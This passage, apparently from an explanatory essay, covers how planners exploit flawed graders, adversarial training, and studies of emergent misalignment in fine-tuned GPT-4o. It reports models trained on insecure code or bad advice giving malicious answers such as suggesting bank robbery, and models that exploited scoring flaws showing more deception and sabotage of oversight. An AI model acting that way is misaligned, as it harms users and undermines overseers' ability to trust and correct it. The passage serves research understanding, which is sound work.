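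However, a system can represent something without acting on it, as the network trained on merged labels did with airplanes and dogs. An advanced AI system might likewise represent what its users want, because this helps it predict their behavior, while its actions depend on something else. A digit classifier is poorly suited to studying this gap, since training directly rewards it for using its digit concept and it has no other task.

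What the network learns also depends on the data, as the coloured digits showed. A concept that works on ordinary inputs may also fail when someone searches for its weak points, and planning makes this problem worse because it is itself a search. Suppose a grader judges all but one in a million plans correctly, and gives the misjudged ones its highest scores. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random plans has about a 0.01% chance of choosing a misjudged one. With ten million plans, the chance is 99.995%. The grader is the same in both cases, and an accuracy test on ordinary plans would hardly reveal the danger.

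Justin Gilmer and colleagues found a geometric version of this problem in *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on ten million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most directions, so a search could still find points that it misclassified.

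Rare successes cause a related problem. In a video game, pressing buttons at random might beat the first strong opponent less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model trained on a million random games would therefore have no examples of what happens afterwards. Its training loss would not depend on its predictions about those situations, even though a planner trying to win would rely on them.

Adversarial training offers some hope. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for larger ones that still changed the classifiers' answers. They allowed changes of up to 30 on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. These changes also affected the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The training had apparently moved the classifiers' boundaries closer to the ones people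 use.

The results on digits are less encouraging. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network using gradients, the changes that fooled it often made sense to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7. But the network's resistance didn't carry over to the other kinds of attack that Schott and colleagues tried.

It is also unclear how to apply adversarial training to plans. Researchers have a correct label for every attack on a digit image because they assume that a slightly altered 4 is still a 4. But a small change to a plan can turn a safe proposal into a dangerous one, and there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may alter. Unlike a digit classifier, a system that acts in the world also influences which situations it meets next, so its mistakes may build on one another and lead it further from its training data.

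### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Work on language models since 2025 has shown that generalisation beyond the objective can be harmful. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) write in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

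*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control experiment that presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Training rewarded the model for producing the same code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user suggests that the author is careless or hostile, but giving it to students in a security course doesn't.

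Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to code. They generated incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the corresponding correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

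They also varied the kind of training:

| Training | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|
| Incorrect advice, on a model with no safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards incorrect answers | Broad misalignment |
| Exploiting flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Human-written data | Broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was slightly misaligned |
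| 200 harmless examples after insecure code | Misalignment fully suppressed |

The reinforcement learning result bears most directly on the question about loss functions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from complete answers, which might show signs of bad intent, whereas in reinforcement learning it receives only a score for each answer it produces. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a sparse signal could have this effect because the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour, which training only had to activate.

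They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to what they call a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from those of fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The feature meets the stricter definition of an internal concept from the digit case, because the model's output depends on it.

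Two later studies support the idea of a pre-existing persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient instead only reduced it to 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. The form of the training examples mattered as well as their subject, because fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

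Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best result. Their automated judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

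Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space associated with misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. When the researchers prompted a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness didn't depend on distance from the fine-tuning data.

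These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to one evil character that behaves the same way everywhere. They don't explain why removing a persona feature suppressed misalignment in some experiments. Fine-tuning may activate such features more strongly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, though this wouldn't explain why the directions for code and medical advice differ so much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions, and that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

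Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This is only one way of searching, but the result fits the earlier argument about shared features, that one general change could fit many examples more easily than a separate change for each.

Developers can't detect this kind of change from the training loss, which measures only performance on the narrow task. They have to test the model on unrelated questions or examine its activations. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their 44 test questions revealed any misalignment, which could give developers an early warning.
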